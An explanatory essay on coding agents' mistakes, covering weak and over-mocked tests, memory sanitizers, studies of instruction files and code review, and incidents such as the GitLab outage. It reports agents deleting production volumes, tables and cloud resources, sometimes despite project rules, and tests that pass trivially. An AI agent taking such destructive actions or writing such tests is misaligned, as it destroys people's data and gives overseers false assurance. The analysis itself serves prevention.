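In an example from *SWE Atlas* (2026), GPT-5.4 tested a function that processes incoming mail. It chose a case in which the messages had already been seen, so the correct result was zero and nothing changed. The test still passed after the researchers replaced the whole function with `return 0`. They also found that agents rarely test what a function should not do or what should stay unchanged. Such tests would catch a deletion of the wrong record.

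### Stand-ins without preconditions

Programmers often replace a slow or dangerous function with a stand-in, called a mock, while testing. This avoids deleting real customers, but the mock has only the preconditions that the author of the test gives it. An agent could test the delete button like this:

```python
def test_delete_button():
    customer = customer_with_open_invoice()
    with patch("support.delete_customer") as stand_in:
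        on_delete_clicked(customer)
    stand_in.assert_called_once_with(customer.id)
```

The customer has an open invoice this time, but the test still passes because the stand-in accepts any call. The test even requires the button to make the call that would stop the billing program.

In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Some of the others may contain agents' work, since the researchers could identify an agent only if the commit named it. Agents relied mostly on plain mocks, while other developers used fakes more, which are simplified working versions. A fake `delete_customer` could keep a list of open invoices and reject the deletion of a customer who has one.

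Agents don't seem to write better mocks than models without tools. In *Executable but Unfaithful*, Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave models and agents 165 tasks in which they had to write the missing mocks for a test. The agents' tests ran successfully more often, at least in Java, but their mocks were no closer to the reference mocks in behaviour and no better at finding faults.

Mocks can still catch some errors that an ordinary test would miss. Ning and colleagues describe a payment function that should retry after a timeout and stop once the bank authorises the payment. A faulty version sends another request after the authorisation. Both versions return "true", but a mock of the bank can count the requests and reveal the extra one.

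The remaining errors occur in components that the tests replace with mocks. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) reports a feature that produced empty output because a length limit cut off a language model's answer. The tests had used a mock in place of the language model, so the problem appeared only when someone ran the real system.

### Memory sanitizers and monitoring

A memory sanitizer detects errors such as use-after-free while a program runs. AddressSanitizer, a common one for C and C++, has the compiler add a check to each memory access. It also marks freed memory as off limits and delays its reuse, so that a later access produces an error instead of silently reading whatever data has since been stored there.

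A sanitizer reports only errors that occur during a run in which it is enabled. The Linux kernel's sanitizer could detect the double free in the driver example, but only in a test that detaches the device. Miri, which Bun adopted, generally can't run C code, so it would have been of little use for the pipe that Bun shares with libuv.

Monitoring covers the live system. An alert on the number of invoices processed each night would show the shop that billing had stopped, but not why. A spending alert would have revealed the oversized Microsoft database within a month instead of six. Where deletions have a grace period, as on Railway, monitoring can alert someone in time to undo them.

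### The earliest check for each incident

The table below benefits from hindsight, and each check in it helps only if somebody thinks of it beforehand. The table gives the most likely explanation where the facts are uncertain.

| Incident | Earliest check that would have caught it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's delete button (invented example) | A rule that only `retention.py` may call `delete_customer` | Before the code runs |
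| Bun's pipe | A `close` function that takes ownership; in the event, a second model caught the error | Before the code runs |
| Bun's `PathString` | A type that records how long the text lasts, so that the compiler rejects the program | Before the code runs |
| Wisp's database | A rule against using one address for both databases | Before the command runs |
| The Supabase database | A comparison of the shadow database's address with a list of production addresses | Before the command runs |
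| The crash on Cloudflare Workers | A test in Cloudflare's own runtime, without mocks | Before deployment |
| Gemini CLI's missing files | The full path of the new folder | Just before the first `move` |
| The 48,218 live files | The deletion guard, or a listing that marks junctions | Just before the deletion |
| PocketOS's volume | A lookup of the environments that use the volume | Just before the API request |
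| The 87 tables | A label inside the database that identifies it as production | Just before the tables are dropped |
| DataTalks.Club's platform | The creation dates of the resources in the state file | Just before `terraform destroy` |

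## What people who know the codebase must supply

Most of the checks in the previous section depend on a fact or a rule, such as which database addresses belong to production. An agent can find some of these facts itself, but it can learn others only from a person.

### Three kinds of knowledge

| Where the knowledge is | Example from the online shop | How an agent can get it |
|---|---|---|
| In the repository: code, call sites, documentation, history | The nightly job closes a customer's invoices before deleting the customer | Read `retention.py` |
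| In the running system | This customer has an unpaid invoice | Query the invoice database |
| Recorded nowhere | The shop must keep customer records for seven years | Ask somebody who knows |

Unrecorded knowledge is the hardest to get because nothing in the repository indicates that it is missing. Suppose a shop sends a wholesaler a file of orders every night, and the file always ends with an empty line. An agent tidying the export code adds a call to Python's `strip()`, which removes the empty line. `strip()` works as documented and the tests pass. But the wholesaler's old import program ignores the last line of every file, so it now loses one order a night. Only the employee who added the empty line four years ago, after a phone call from the wholesaler, could have warned the agent.

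A comment beside the line would have recorded this fact in the repository. Without one, an agent could read every file, find no reason for the empty line and wrongly conclude that it has none.

An agent can sometimes use general knowledge to guess why code was written a certain way. For example, an agent that learned in training that businesses have to keep tax records for years might guess that the date filter in `retention.py` is a legal requirement. That guess would be a good reason to ask someone who knows the codebase.

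### Naur's argument about programmers' knowledge

Peter Naur argues in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that a program's text and documentation cannot contain everything its programmers know. He calls this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. People have a theory of an activity if they can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers with a theory of their program can explain how each part relates to the world outside, say why it is as it is, and see how a new demand fits the existing design.

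His main example is a compiler that group A had written and group B wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. Group B received the full annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice from group A. Even so, several of its major proposals ignored facilities that the documentation described at length, and instead added patches that would have spoiled the design. Group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

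Naur argues that changing a program well requires seeing how a new demand resembles what the program already does. He thinks nobody can state the criteria for such a resemblance, any more than for a resemblance between two faces. He concludes that rebuilding a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible".

This conclusion is too strong for agents that can read a whole repository. Language models learn resemblances from examples without anyone stating the criteria, so they may be able to form a theory by reading, even without rules. The compiler example doesn't settle the question either. Group B failed to use the relevant documentation it had, but an agent might do better or worse with the same text.

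Naur's point about the world outside the program is harder to answer, because even an agent that has read the whole repository has no information about the wholesaler's import program.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) seems to support Naur. The study collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about changes to instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`, which tell coding agents how to work in a repository. Three agents with access to the full repository reviewed the same changes and raised only 1.3–3.9% of those concerns. Some of the concerns depended on inside knowledge. On one Nvidia project, for example, the developer had decided to focus on Python 3.12 and leave graphics processors for later, but Codex recommended the opposite on both points.

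But the agents also missed simple mistakes. Of 76 concerns about things like spelling and layout, one agent raised two and the others raised none. Noticing a typo doesn't require inside knowledge, so the low scores must have other causes as well. An agent got credit only for raising the same concern as the human, and 648 of the concerns were about something missing, where reviewers can reasonably name different things. Yang and colleagues don't report how often a second human would have matched the first. They also trimmed the Git history to prevent cheating, which may have removed explanations of past decisions.

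### Contracts, names and types

The simplest way to pass on a precondition is to write it in the function's documentation:

```python
def delete_customer(id: CustomerId) -> None:
    """Permanently delete the customer record.

    First close the customer's invoices, or billing will stop.
    Keep the record for seven years after the last purchase.
    Questions: billing team.
    """
```

An agent sees this text only if it opens the function, but the name appears in every search result and at every call site. Some libraries therefore put a warning in the name. React, a library for building web pages, has `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, which can let an attacker's script into the page. The shop could rename its function `delete_customer_after_seven_years`.

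The renaming experiments suggest that such a name would influence models. But a name has room for only one or two conditions, and an agent can ignore the warning, as it could with Android's `commitAllowingStateLoss()`.

The `ClosedAccount` type from the previous section is stricter than a name, but nobody could write it until somebody knew that the invoices matter.

A company can't rename or retype another company's function, but it can wrap it. PocketOS could have given its agents a function `delete_staging_volume(name)` that looked up the volume and refused to delete it if production used it. This would have helped only if the agents had no other way to call `volumeDelete`.

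### Do instruction files help?

Some rules don't belong to any one function. A common place for them is an instruction file, which the program around the model adds to the prompt at the start of each session. The shop's file might contain these lines:

> Keep every customer record for seven years after the last purchase, because the tax office may ask for it. This applies to any code that deletes from the customer database. If a task seems to need an earlier deletion, stop and ask the billing team.

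The second sentence covers an agent that avoids `delete_customer` and writes `db.customers.delete(id)` itself.

Instruction files don't seem to help agents solve more tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such files. With the developers' files, the success rate was 2.4% higher on average, which could easily be chance. With files generated by a model, it was 2% lower, which could also be chance, although the difference between the two kinds of file was statistically significant. Both kinds made the agents take more steps and raised the cost of a task by about a fifth on average. Many of the files included overviews of the repository, but these didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

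*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found much the same in a smaller study of two agents. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without an instruction file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. In the narrowly failed runs that Khatri examined, the agents had usually lacked skill rather than a fact about the project.

One fact did seem to change Claude Code's behaviour. The instruction file for a project called opshin warned that its full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with it. The comparison covers only a few tasks, so the difference may be chance, but an agent can't learn this sort of fact from code without running it.

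Neither study shows whether instruction files prevent harmful calls. Both counted a task as solved if the tests passed, and a file that prevented one wrong deletion in a thousand tasks would hardly change the share of tasks solved. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to instructions that the repository doesn't already contain, such as unusual conventions, so the seven-year rule would belong in one.

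Studies disagree about how reliably agents follow these files. In the ETH Zurich tests, agents used the Python tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) used scripts to check agents' commits in real projects against individual instructions. Of the 2,053 instructions they could check, agents always followed 54.4% and never followed 37.3%.

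These percentages are rough. About a quarter of the instructions had only one commit to check. The researchers also examined 94 of the scripts by hand and found that only 67 tested the instruction correctly. Some of the rest were too strict, for instance treating an example in the file as a requirement, while others passed commits unrelated to the instruction.

Voria and colleagues also had to exclude instructions that leave no trace in a commit, such as "run the linter". "Look up a volume's environment before deleting it" is another such instruction, so their result doesn't show how often agents would follow it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that nothing in an instruction file confirms that an agent has followed it, so a missed rule may go unnoticed. PocketOS's agent deleted the volume even though the company had project rules.

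The instruction file can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues found that about 72% of changes to instruction files received no substantive review. One file told agents to build a program with a version of the Go language that did not yet exist. That mistake would probably cause an error, but an outdated rule about closing invoices might not.

### Review by the code's owner

A code owner is a person or team responsible for certain files. On GitHub, a project can require the owner's approval before anyone merges a change to those files. If the billing team had owned `delete_customer`, it would probably have rejected the delete button.

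But GitHub might never have requested the billing team's approval. The agent's change adds a call to `delete_customer` in a file that belongs to the support team and leaves the file containing the function untouched, so only the support team has to approve it. The shop would need an extra check that requests the billing team's approval whenever a change adds such a call. Code review also doesn't cover commands that an agent runs directly, such as the request that deleted PocketOS's volume.

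Many changes by agents get no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from coding agents on GitHub. Of these, 61.38% had no recorded review, and humans took part in reviewing only about 16%. Some developers may have read the changes before submitting them, which the records wouldn't show.

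In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, the agents' were more likely to be reviewed. 28.92% of them had no review, compared with 34.52% of the humans'. But humans were the only reviewers for 25.21% of the reviewed human pull requests, compared with 8.08% of the reviewed agent pull requests.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. Developers adopted 56.5% of human reviewers' code suggestions and 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions. Adoption doesn't prove that a suggestion was right, because developers may trust people more.

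No one seems to have published a figure for the share of errors in agents' changes that human reviewers catch. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that earlier studies reveal little about how individual reviewers assess such changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) offers indirect evidence. It traced bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs and found no sign that merged changes by agents carried a higher risk of defects than those by people. But this method counts only bugs that somebody later fixed in the code, so it would miss a deleted customer record.

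*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of agents' code is a dead end. It says people are unreliable at finding deep logical errors and approve agents' code because it looks right and the tests pass. It proposes that a second agent review the code, and that humans step in when an agent reports uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold.

The argument about overloaded reviewers is plausible, but reporting uncertainty wouldn't help with the delete button, because neither agent would detect any reason to be uncertain. A threshold that sent every new deletion of customer data to the billing team would catch the problem, but somebody who knows the business would have to choose it.

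### GitLab's deletion of its own database

People also run correct commands on the wrong target, so one might object that none of this has much to do with agents. GitLab, a company that hosts code, did so on 31 January 2017. It had two database servers, a primary that served the website and a secondary that kept a copy. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) gives this sequence:

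1. The secondary had fallen too far behind, so an engineer emptied its data directory and ran `pg_basebackup` to copy everything again from the primary.
2. `pg_basebackup` appeared to hang, even after the engineers had changed several settings.
3. At about 23:30, one engineer suspected that the earlier attempts had left files in the directory, and decided to empty it again.
4. The engineer ran the deletion on the primary by mistake and stopped it a second or two after noticing. About 300 GB of data was already gone.

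The condition that failed was:

{this terminal is connected to the secondary} delete the data directory {the secondary is ready for a new copy}

The engineer could have checked this by looking up the server's name. The reason for the deletion was also mistaken, because `pg_basebackup` normally waits silently until the primary starts sending data. A colleague knew this but wasn't there, and neither GitLab's instructions nor the official documentation made it clear. An agent might have learned it from the public source code of `pg_basebackup`.

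GitLab then found that its daily backups had been failing because of mismatched software versions. Its mail system had rejected the warnings, and nobody was responsible for testing the backups. The company recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer had happened to make about six hours earlier. It lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

The objection is right that this error isn't unique to agents, and neither are most of the remedies. GitLab planned to show more clearly on the command line which server a user was on, to test recovery automatically, and to make someone responsible for keeping data safe. It gave recovery priority over blocking dangerous commands. All these measures would also protect against an agent's errors.

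### What is different about agents

An agent can get from a problem to a command much faster than a person can. GitLab's engineers spent about half an hour on `pg_basebackup` before the deletion, which gave a better-informed colleague some chance to step in. Claude Code began creating Grigorev's duplicate resources before he could react.

Agents also make more calls, and many companies use the same model, so one misunderstanding can cause damage in several places. Claude Code made the same shadow-database mistake in the Wisp and Supabase cases. The shared model may not be the reason, since azarapersi reported the same mistake without mentioning an agent.

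The GitLab engineer will probably check the server's name for the rest of their career. A coding agent starts its next session with only its training and its prompt, so a lesson lasts only if a person or the agent writes it in a file that later sessions load. Each session begins like Naur's group B without group A's advice. One advantage of written lessons is that one line in an instruction file reaches every later session, whereas a company has to teach each new engineer separately.

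### When an agent should ask

An agent should ask a person only about things it can't find by reading the code or safely querying the system. Even then, some questions aren't worth the interruption. Let *p* be the probability that a condition fails, *L* the loss if it does and *c* the cost of asking. If the answer is reliable, asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a question takes £5 worth of somebody's time. If there is a 2% chance that deleting a customer will cost the shop £10,000 in unsent invoices, the expected loss is £200, so the agent should ask. If there is a 50% chance that somebody will dislike a variable's name and spend £1 worth of time changing it, the expected loss is 50p, so the agent shouldn't ask.

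The agent has to estimate *p*, the probability that the condition does not hold, and its estimate may be wrong. If it wrongly believes a volume belongs to staging, it will put *p* near zero and never ask. For an irreversible action, a safer rule is for the agent to ask unless it has seen evidence that the condition holds.

Too many questions also cause problems. Answering forty a day at three minutes each takes two hours, and people may stop reading them carefully, as with requests for approval. According to *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing questions, models that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions, and an older method, ClarifyGPT, asks many unnecessary ones. ClarifyGPT has a model write several versions of a program and asks about the points where they behave differently.

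ClarifyGPT's approach would also miss some important questions. If five versions of the delete button all call `delete_customer` without closing the invoices, they behave identically, so the approach would not prompt a question about the invoices.

The wording of a question affects how useful the answer is. Somebody who hasn't thought about invoices may say yes to "May I add a delete button?" A better question would be: "The nightly job closes a customer's invoices and deletes only customers who last bought something over seven years ago. Must the button follow both rules?" This treats the existing code as a clue to the rules but leaves the person to confirm them. *SWE-Clar* (2026) similarly tells its agents that existing behaviour is "evidence, not proof" of what the client wants from the new code.

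The agent also has to ask someone who can answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies separately which missing information affects a task and which questions users can answer. In the shop, the support manager who requested the button can say where it should go on the page, but the question about invoices has to go to the billing team.
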